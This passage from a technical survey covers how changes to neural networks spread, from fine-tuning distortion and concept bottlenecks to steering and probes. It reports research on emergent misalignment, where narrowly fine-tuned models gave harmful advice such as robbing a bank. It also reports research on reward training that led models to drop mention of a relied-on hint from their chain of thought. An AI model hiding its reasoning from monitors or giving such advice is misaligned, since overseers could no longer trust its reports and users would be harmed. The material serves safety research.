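They measured this by changing each nonzero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three images, while theirs always scored above zero. The score was highest at a particular depth for each image and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks. But it measures how well the image stays recognizable after a change, not how meaningful the change is, so a weight that did nothing would also pass.

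Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include Lehman and Stanley, change the loss instead. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the main network's activations, and add its error to the main loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{compress}}.$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ starts at zero so that the main network starts learning its task first. In one version, the autoencoder compresses each hidden unit's response to all 65,536 pixels into two numbers, which is much easier if the response is regular. The autoencoder is trained only on the activations it already reconstructs best, because it might otherwise adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them. In networks trained this way to draw the butterfly, the hidden units were visibly more orderly.

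They then tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Such networks often *grok*, meaning they fit the training examples early but start to solve new ones only much later. Among networks trained with weight decay, the added loss cut the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on new examples by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, the factor was over 100. These figures count the transformer's training steps, not the computation the autoencoder needs.

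The ordinary transformer in that comparison, trained with weight decay and no autoencoder, fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on new examples. By then its hidden units showed highly regular patterns, which had formed gradually. So a network trained on its task loss with weight decay can develop orderly internal structure, at least on a small mathematical problem.

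In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found structured representations in transformers trained without weight decay. For example, if there are two hidden switches, each on or off, tracking the probabilities of all four combinations takes three numbers, because the probabilities sum to one. If the switches are independent given what the network has seen, two numbers are enough, one for each switch.

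Their transformers learned from sequences that merged the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens. Nothing in the data marked the five parts. A joint representation would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, and a factored one in $5 \times 2 = 10$. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would need 135. Even when the processes were not quite separable, the networks started with a factored representation, although it made their predictions worse, and added dimensions only later.

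This counts against the idea that a single final loss always mixes independent things together. But Shai and colleagues use "factored" to describe how information is laid out in the activations. A network could keep five processes in separate directions and still update each one through several duplicate mechanisms, which would make it fractured in the sense used for the skull. Their transformers were also trained on many combinations of the five processes, so separating them saved a lot of space, whereas the skull network was trained on only one skull.

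These results fit the design view best. The entanglement view is right that the final loss doesn't determine how a network organizes its computation, but wiring, depth, regularization and data can all make that organization more orderly. The service view is most accurate near the output of a well-trained classifier, where neural collapse leaves little in the representation beyond what is needed for the decision.

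### Evidence from language models

The evidence for fracture in large models is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers also found that an image generator released in 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

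They take these failures as signs that the models had separate mechanisms for different contexts. But a shared mechanism could fail in the same way if it got bad input. GPT-3 might have had one procedure for adding but applied it to the wrong number of geese. Later success doesn't settle whether the mechanism is shared either, since the network trained to produce the skull has perfect output despite its disordered representation.

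Studies that look inside models are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite work that found a network trained on the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules for particular squares instead of one rule for the whole board. Other work they cite found that language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb that each apply only to certain numbers.

If large models are often fractured, some interpretability claims would suffer much more than others:

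| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of fracture |
|---|---|---|
| This layer contains information about wet roads | A probe that passes a control | None |
| The output depends on this feature for these inputs | The output changes more than under a random change of equal size | None |
| The output does not depend on this feature | No effect, even with compensation blocked | Harder, because duplicates may exist |
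| This is how the model adds numbers | The same intervention works in every context | The claim may be false outside the contexts tested |

The last two matter most for safety, because they are claims about inputs that nobody has tried.

Activation patching could show whether the disorder persists in large models. Researchers would choose something a model does correctly in many contexts, such as adding small numbers of animals, coins or days, and find the activations that carry the total. They would copy those activations from one prompt to another and count how often the second answer changes to the first prompt's total. If this worked 90% of the time between two prompts about animals and 85% of the time between animals and coins, the model would probably represent totals in one way. If it worked only 10% of the time between animals and coins, whichever combination of layers they tried,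 the representation would be fractured. To measure entanglement, they would also count how often unrelated parts of the answer changed.

Moving a total tests only the result of the addition, so the researchers would also have to move the numbers being added and the intermediate steps. Running the test on small networks built with either one adding mechanism or several copies would show whether it can tell the two apart. The researchers could then repeat it on models of increasing size that all answer correctly. If transfer between contexts improved with size, that would support the hope that more data and larger models unify what smaller ones keep separate. If transfer stayed low, large models would have the same problem as the skull.

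## Can one part be changed while the rest stays the same?

One part of a network can change while the rest stays the same if nothing outside that part uses what it computes. This is usually true of a readout that serves a single purpose, but not of a representation that serves many, and most useful changes to a large model involve such a representation. Sculley and colleagues' principle that changing anything changes everything is therefore too broad for readouts but nearly true for shared layers.

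Suppose a car's neural network has a steering readout $r_s$ and a braking readout $r_b$, and both use the representation $h$. An engineer fine-tunes the shared layers to steer better, which changes the representation of some image by $\Delta h$. Even if the engineer leaves the braking readout unchanged, the braking command changes by $r_b^{\top}\Delta h$. The command stays the same only if $\Delta h$ is at right angles to $r_b$, and training on the steering loss does not ensure this.

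### How a new readout distorts good features

People often adapt a pretrained network by adding a new readout with random weights and then fine-tuning every layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how the new readout can damage the features below it. (This Kumar did not work on the skull networks.) They analysed a network with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = v^{\top}Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the readout. With the squared error $(\hat{y}-y)^2$, the gradient for the features is

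$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = 2(\hat{y}-y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

Here the readout $v$ replaces the downstream Jacobian as a factor. For a given error, a readout twice as large moves the features twice as far, and a random readout moves them in a random direction. The input $x$ is also a factor, so for any input $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs, the features $Bu$ don't change. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of the training inputs but leaves those of some other inputs unchanged, and the same readout has to work for both.

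A small steering example shows the damage. Let $x_1$ be the correction a car needs according to the lane markings, and $x_2$ the correction according to the kerb, with only one of them visible at a time. The pretrained feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with both weights equal to 1, which is ideal, and the right command is $x_1 + x_2$. All the fine-tuning images show lane markings and no kerb. With very small steps, training keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant and stops when $vb_1 = 1$. These are the results for three starting readouts, where the correct output is 1 in both of the last two columns:

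| Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Final $b_2$ | Output, markings | Output, kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. But in the first two, part of the adjustment came from the feature and part from the readout, and the feature changed only for lane markings. As a result, those two networks steer the car too little or too much when it has to follow a kerb.

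Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks whose training inputs leave enough directions uncovered. If the pretrained features are close to ideal, the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a bound that grows with

$$\left|(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2\right|,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting readout and $v_\star$ the ideal one. The bound holds at every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

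The remedy is to freeze the features, fit the readout, and only then fine-tune everything. In the last row of the table, the readout starts at the right value, so there is no error and nothing moves. The team proves that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, and tested it on real image classifiers when they are not. They trained on six data sets and tested on new images of the same kind, as well as on ten sets of images that differed from the training data:

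| What training updates | Familiar images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest for a network trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning all the layers gave 55.5% accuracy, and training only the readout gave 79.7%. Full fine-tuning was better on the two test sets that closely imitated the training data, and also when the pretrained features were worse, since there is more to gain from changing poor features.

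Measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On one data set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of images similar to the training data by 0.0188 on average and those of dissimilar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 13%, whereas some features in the linear model don't move at all. Fitting the readout first reduced both distances to about 0.001. So the evidence that a bad readout disturbs the features is strong, but in deep networks the disturbance also reaches inputs unlike the training data.

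### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the request presented it as material for a security course.

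This last control suggests that the model learned something about the kind of author who would write such code without a warning. Suppose its tendency to write insecure code is $g + 0.5s$, where $g$ is a general carelessness that affects every answer and $s$ is a habit specific to code. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its influence on the total, so to raise the total by 1, it raises $g$ by 0.8 and $s$ by 0.4. The increase in $g$ makes every other answer more careless too. Raising $s$ alone by 2 would have raised the total by the same amount without this side effect.

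Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for something like $g$ inside GPT-4o. (This is a group at OpenAI, not the Wang and colleagues who studied local learning.) They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. Training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused it, while training on good advice on the same subjects did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

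To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, fitted to activations on text from the model's original training. They then went through three steps:

1. Run the model on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and pick the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, and see whether its answers become harmful.
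3. Subtract the direction from the fine-tuned model's activations, and see whether its answers improve.

The strongest of the ten features that stood out, named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The likely explanation is that the original model already used these features to represent characters in text, and that strengthening them was an easy way to make bad advice more probable. Strengthening them also affected every other subject where the features were in use.

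Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this explanation by removing the shared directions during fine-tuning. To find them beforehand, Nadaf had a 14-billion-weight model read the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations. After ordinary fine-tuning on reckless advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced the rate to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

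But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for this narrow behaviour dropped from 0.902 to zero, so the method did not keep the narrow change while preventing the broad one. Nadaf points out that this score isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same scale as the broad measure. Removing the directions after training reduced misalignment by only 36%, so either the finished model had other ways to produce it or the intervention was too weak.

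Replications suggest that emergent misalignment is common in some very large models and unreliable in smaller ones. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, fine-tuning each on insecure and secure code with two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure code in all four of its models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. In Nadaf's own runs with code on the 14-billion-weight model, the original contrast between insecure code and the same code presented as educational disappeared. Misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version.

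Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the misalignment is a side effect of training too long. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version whose alignment did not differ significantly from the matching model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that showed the effect, this version had learned 93% of the coding task on average. When trained on reckless medical advice, however, all 12 models became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task before that happened.

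Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also had little success separating the narrow task from broad misalignment. In most of their runs, broad misalignment grew steadily as the loss on the narrow data fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower loss. These results are compatible if insecure code depends partly on skills specific to code, while bad medical and financial advice depends mostly on general carelessness. Early stopping would then work only where the network already has a separate way to do the narrow task.

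### From the answer back to the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, and its developers may score only the answer. Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that this kind of training can change the reasoning too. They identify two causes, which are easiest to see in the rule for reinforcement learning. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. If $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards a correct answer and $R_{\text{style}}$ penalizes some property of the answer's wording, training follows the average of

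$$(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{style}})\,\big[\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

The first cause is shared weights. The product $R_{\text{style}}\nabla \log p(y \mid x,z)$ makes the penalized wording less likely in answers, but the same weights also generate the reasoning, so the wording can become less likely there too.

The second cause is that the model conditions its answer on its reasoning. Suppose answers contain a penalized word 80% of the time when the reasoning contains it and 20% of the time otherwise. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is 0.6 higher when the reasoning avoids the word. The gradient term $R_{\text{style}}\nabla \log p(z \mid x)$ then reinforces such reasoning, even though the penalty applies only to the answer.

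Each cause of spillover needs its own remedy, because removing one leaves the other in place. Using two models with separate weights, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, prevents the first kind. Targeted reward prevents the second by deleting $R_{\text{style}}\nabla \log p(z \mid x)$ from the update, so the reasoning is trained only on task success.

An earlier note by the same group, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, describes the first experiments, on a model with 4 billion weights. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector. Penalizing the word "detector" in its answers could also remove the word from its reasoning. Separate models sometimes prevented this, but results varied widely between runs. In another task, penalizing a phrase almost completely removed it from the reasoning with no loss of performance. When a language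 model judged the content of the answers instead, the average success rate fell by 11 percentage points.

The later paper tests both remedies in three settings, with ten runs for each result:

| Task | Penalized in the answer | Effect on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle | Mentioning the file that holds the solution | Fewer mentions | Mentions restored, reward still high |
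| Factoring a derivative | Writing the derivative in expanded form | Expanded form disappears | Mostly restored, same reward |
| Questions with a hint | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions | Mentions restored, reward near zero |

In the first and third settings, the model still relied on the solution file or the hint, so its written reasoning became a less complete record of how it reached the answer. In the derivative task, the expanded form is itself a step in the working, so the model may have stopped writing it because it had started to factor in another way. That would still be a side effect of scoring the answer, but it wouldn't make the record less accurate.

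The remedies worked well in two settings and failed in the third, where even a single remedy reduced the reward. The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in commercial models is uncertain. But the results do show that developers can't assume the reasoning will stay the same just because they never score it.

### Steering a representation directly

Steering requires no retraining. It adds a multiple of a chosen direction $w$ to the activations $h$ while the network runs, giving $h + cw$. The weights don't change, so turning steering off restores the original network exactly. But while it is on, it can affect every later computation that uses $h$.

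Steering adds $c\,w$ to a representation, which changes the output of a linear readout $r$ by $c\,r^{\top}w$. Suppose the target readout is $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated one is $(0.3, 0.95)$. Steering by 2 along $(1, 0)$ raises the target output by 2 and the unrelated one by 0.6. Steering by 2 along $(0.95, -0.3)$ would raise the target output by 1.9 and leave the other unchanged. But an engineer has to know the unrelated readout to choose this direction, and a large model uses each representation in far too many ways to list.

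Large doses cause a different problem by pushing activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Wang and colleagues limited their steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Nadaf added the persona directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned. As the dose increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. At higher doses, coherence collapsed. A random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any dose in the same range.

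How much steering degrades a representation before it takes effect depends on the direction. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) describes steering in a vision model trained to recognize individual animals. Steering along the direction for an animal's sex had a targeted effect well before the representation broke down. Steering along the direction for age had to be stronger, and it had an effect only after the representation had degraded substantially.

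Side effects can also be beneficial. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on a Llama-3.3-70B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Steering the model toward honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4%. It also cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%, although the steering vector was meant to represent only honesty.

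Coherence is a weak test of whether unrelated abilities have survived, because a steered model could write fluent sentences while getting worse at arithmetic or translation. A better test would measure these abilities at each steering strength and compare the results with those from random vectors of equal size. Almost any large disturbance will do some harm, so the comparison is needed to tell whether this particular direction does more.

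The same intervention can have the opposite effect if it is applied during training. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a 7-billion-weight model away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimizer compensated for the steering. This would be an example of training coupling, because the weights would have adapted to a change made elsewhere in the network. The result is tentative because there was only one run per condition.

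### Do old probes survive fine-tuning?

A probe or steering vector fitted to one version of a model may stop working after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a representation from $h$ to $h + \Delta h$, the score of an old probe with weights $w$ changes by $w^{\top}\Delta h$. When this change is the same for every input, the probe still ranks inputs in the same order, but its threshold is wrong. For example, a probe that reports a concept whenever its score exceeds 0.5 will start giving false alarms if fine-tuning adds 0.4 to every score. When the change varies between inputs, the ranking can change too, and moving the threshold won't fix that.

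Most evidence so far suggests that old directions survive short fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fitted their autoencoder to text from GPT-4o's original training, before the model had learned to act as an assistant, yet its features could still reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nadaf's directions also came from the model before fine-tuning, and removing them after fine-tuning still had a partial effect.

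A steering vector can still work after fine-tuning has rotated the direction it was fitted to, so its success doesn't show that the direction stayed the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* draws that conclusion from an honesty vector that was fitted to Llama-3.3-70B before the model was trained on financial advice and still worked afterwards. If the honesty direction had turned by 45 degrees, the old vector would still have about 71% of its effect along the new direction, and scaling it up somewhat would make up the rest. Fitting a new vector to the fine-tuned model and comparing the two would show how far the direction had moved.

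In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, probes fitted separately to the pretrained and fine-tuned vision models detected an animal's sex and age about equally well. This shows that the information survived fine-tuning, but not that a probe fitted to the pretrained model would still work on the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning may have changed the basis, and a newly fitted probe would adapt to that change.

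Fine-tuning can also shift activations along a direction that researchers already use. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student model was trained on number sequences written by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the change in the student's activations had a similarity of more than 0.5 to the steering vector, where 1 is a perfect match. A threshold along that direction set before this training could easily be wrong afterwards, even if the direction still had the same meaning.

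All of these fine-tunes were brief compared with the training that produced the models. Wang and colleagues caution that longer and broader fine-tuning might change the representations enough to require other tools. After each round of training, an old probe should therefore be rechecked on labelled examples to see whether it still ranks them correctly and whether its threshold still works. To learn how quickly probes lose accuracy, researchers would have to follow one probe through a long series of model updates without refitting it.

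### Freezing the upstream part

The one exact way to hold a representation fixed is to freeze every weight that helps compute it. Every input then has the same representation as before, so old probes and all other readouts of it keep working. This holds regardless of the data, the loss or the length of training.

*Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two small networks, or heads, to a frozen language model. Both read the model's internal activations as it generates text. One head predicts whether the model can handle the task or should pass it to a larger one. The other decides whether to ask for more information, use a tool or decline to answer. The heads have separate losses and read different layers, and neither can alter the language model. An engineer can therefore retrain or replace one head without changing what the other computes for a given text.

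In a test on Android app tasks, a model with 4 billion weights completed 47% of the tasks and one with 32 billion completed 58%. When the first head chose between them, they completed 60% at about a tenth of the larger model's cost. Another pair of models completed 56% together, compared with 59% for the larger model alone, but still at a much lower cost.

When the old representation is frozen, a new readout can use only the information it makes available. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, training the readout alone gave 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while fine-tuning every layer gave 97.3%. On satellite images, the figures were 49.1% and 56.5%. *VocalGrad* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a language model that processes sound. Tuning only its output layer gave 88% to 99% accuracy on volume, background noise and roughness, while tuning all the layers brought most categories close to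 100%. Freezing reduces accuracy only slightly when the original training happened to preserve the information the new task needs, but nobody can guarantee that it did.

Freezing the representation doesn't protect other outputs that pass through the same readout. A language model uses one output layer for every subject, so tuning that layer to describe sounds may also change how the model writes about history. Protecting those answers requires a separate head, or a switch that uses the tuned layer only for sounds. (Designers can also confine updates to chosen weights from the start of training.)

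A new readout can also change later representations without any change to the upstream weights, because if it produces a different word, that word becomes part of the input for the next step. The guarantee holds for a given input, but the new readout may alter which inputs the network receives. The same is true of the staged car, where a change in steering changes the view of the road that the network receives next.

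Some changes to a network trained end to end leave the rest of it unaffected. For example, someone can freeze the upstream layers and add a new head without changing any existing output. Changing shared upstream layers, however, can alter existing outputs, sometimes in surprising places, and often requires other parts to readjust. How often these problems arise depends on where the designer puts the boundary between shared and separate parts.

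### Evidence that a change stayed local

When the rest of the network isn't frozen, engineers have to check for side effects, and a good result on a standard test can mislead them. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment on their test fell to 0.1%, so the model looked fully repaired. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

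*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined a similar repair more closely, in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. On the eight usual questions, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. When the same questions came with a coding instruction that resembled the insecure-code training data, two of the eight still produced substantial misalignment.

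Tests for side effects should therefore include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data as well as prompts that don't. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple model using only activations from before fine-tuning could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. Engineers could first test the questions predicted to get the least aligned answers, along with a random sample in case the predictions are wrong.

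They also need a control, because almost any fine-tuning has some side effects. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum, and even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original would not separate the effect of the particular data from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The control should be a model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on data that has the same format and length and differs only in the content being tested.

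Finding no significant difference after a change doesn't show that the rest of the model stayed the same. If a model gives no harmful answers to 720 prompts, the true rate could still be about 0.4%, or thousands of harmful answers in a million conversations. Engineers should decide in advance how large a side effect they can accept, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger. An average can also hide a large change on a few questions, so they should check each type of question separately.

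All these measurements have to be made while the intended change is at full strength. Nadaf's intervention doesn't meet this condition, because it removed the narrow behaviour too. A convincing demonstration would keep the narrow change intact and hold the side effects below the chosen limit in every context tested, across several random seeds. Even that would support a claim only about inputs like those tested.

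## What does built-in separation cost?

Building separation into a network can have no measurable drawback, or it can multiply the computation the network needs by up to 1,000, depending on what is separated and how strictly. The designs below all train the network on its final output but give people some control over where it computes or stores particular things. Several of the designs with smaller drawbacks leave a route by which the separated parts can still affect each other.

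### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer whose units learn to match concepts that people have named. The rest of the network computes the output from those units alone, much as the staged car's controller receives only 13 labelled numbers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used bottlenecks to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

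Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns an image $x$ into concept values, and $f$ the readout that turns those values into an answer. The true concepts are $c$ and the correct answer is $y$. The loss $L_C$ measures errors in the concepts and $L_Y$ errors in the answer, both added up over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Independent training fits $g$ to minimize $L_C(g(x), c)$ and $f$ to minimize $L_Y(f(c), y)$, so the readout learns from true concepts.
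- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way and freezes it, then fits $f$ to minimize $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, so the readout learns from predicted concepts.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimize $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$.

Only joint training lets errors in the answer change the concept predictions. If $\lambda$ were zero, joint training would be ordinary end-to-end training. The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors, with arthritis graded from 0 to 3. The concept errors for the ordinary network come from linear probes because it has no concept units.

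| Training | X-ray answer | X-ray concepts | Bird answer | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary end to end | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen performance, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, all three versions did worse than the ordinary network. With 112 attributes, an error rate of 3.4% per attribute amounts to nearly four mistakes per photograph.

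Accuracy fell because the answer had to depend on the concepts alone, not because the network had to learn them. Koh and colleagues also trained a network with a concept loss but no bottleneck, so its readout could use other information too, and its error on the birds was only 16.2%.

In return, a person can correct a concept by replacing its value and running the readout again. Suppose a readout averages two grades, one for bone spurs and one for joint narrowing. The network predicts 3 and 1, so the answer is 2. If a radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets its grade to 0, the answer becomes 0.5. In the x-ray experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, independent training gave the best results, because its readout had learned from true concept values.

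Corrections were less effective on the jointly trained bird network. Its readout takes unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so no particular score means "true", and the researchers had to substitute a very high or very low score from the training data. A version whose readout takes probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the version that takes scores.

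A bottleneck can also protect against misleading cues. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

### Leakage

A concept unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a bottleneck has a single unit, for red wings, and must distinguish four equally common species, A, B, C and D. Only A and B have red wings.

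| Species | Red wings | Unit's output | Answer | Answer after setting the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | A | A |
| B | Yes | 0.7 | B | A |
| C | No | 0.3 | C | D |
| D | No | 0.1 | D | D |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit correctly indicates whether each bird has red wings. But the readout also uses the unit's exact value, which identifies the species. If an expert confirms that B has red wings by setting the unit to 1, the answer changes from B to A. Confirming the wing colour of every bird in this way reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, the highest accuracy possible from wing colour alone.

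*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In the example, leakage is 50 percentage points.

Joint training encourages leakage. With the usual logarithmic loss, the outputs in the table have an average concept loss of 0.231. A readout given only the true wing colour can't distinguish between two species, so its loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, while the leaky readout can bring its loss close to zero. Leaking therefore reduces the total loss as long as $\lambda$ is below 3. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the differences between the outputs but may not eliminate them. If the unit outputs 0.99 for A and 0.98 for B, with mirrored values for C and D, leaking reduces the total loss for any $\lambda$ up to about 46, and the readout only needs larger weights to tell the two values apart.

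One of Koh and colleagues' experiments shows the harm. When they reduced $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. They attribute this to units that no longer matched their concepts well, and leakage would produce the same mismatch.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage, which is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a design that represents each concept as a vector scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score therefore means little without a test of whether the answer depends on the concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

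The simplest fix is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the readout. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) propose a fix that works better with gradient-based training. They point out that the usual concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. So they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a loss that pulls each unit toward a value determined only by its concept, 3 if the concept is true and $-3$ if it is false.

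The noise hides small differences. If the unit averages 3.2 for species A and 2.8 for species B, the best possible guess from one noisy value is right only 58% of the time. A guess about whether a concept is true or false is still right 99.9% of the time. The new loss also gives corrections a definite meaning, because there is now a correct value to insert.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead fixes in advance which concepts may influence each other and the answer. This blocks some of the irrelevant paths through which information leaks.

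However, no repair can make up for missing concepts. If the four birds differ only in wing colour and size, and nobody has labelled size, a leak-free bottleneck will be wrong half the time. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes designs that add a second, unlabelled channel, which raises accuracy when the concepts are incomplete but increases leakage. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a channel may carry its own version of a concept, in which case changing the labelled unit no longer changes all the information the readout receives about that concept.

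### Concepts in a model with 8 billion weights

The largest language model of this kind, Steerling-8B, has such a second channel. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens. That was too much text to label by hand, so they built an automated system that extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text.

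The bottleneck comes just before the output layer, where the model writes its representation as a sum of concept directions $e_j$ with strengths $a_j$, plus a remainder $r$. The score of a possible next word, with output weights $w$, is then

$$w^{\top}h = \sum_j a_j\, w^{\top}e_j + w^{\top}r.$$

Each term gives one concept's exact contribution to the score, which a probe can't provide. But the sum would still be exact if a concept were mislabeled, and whatever passes through $r$ is unlabeled.

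On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models had different training data and mostly different designs. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found a small, fixed shift in the exponents of their scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance and model size to computation, and concluded that the concept layer's disadvantage doesn't grow with scale.

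Whether that follows depends on which exponent shifted. If loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.048}$ instead of $C^{-0.050}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, the ratio between the two losses would grow slowly, by 1.4% with every thousandfold increase in $C$.

More surprisingly, the company that makes the model reports that the separation improved with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. If independent researchers confirm this, it will be the best evidence so far that a large model can have named and usable parts.

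### Clusters of neurons

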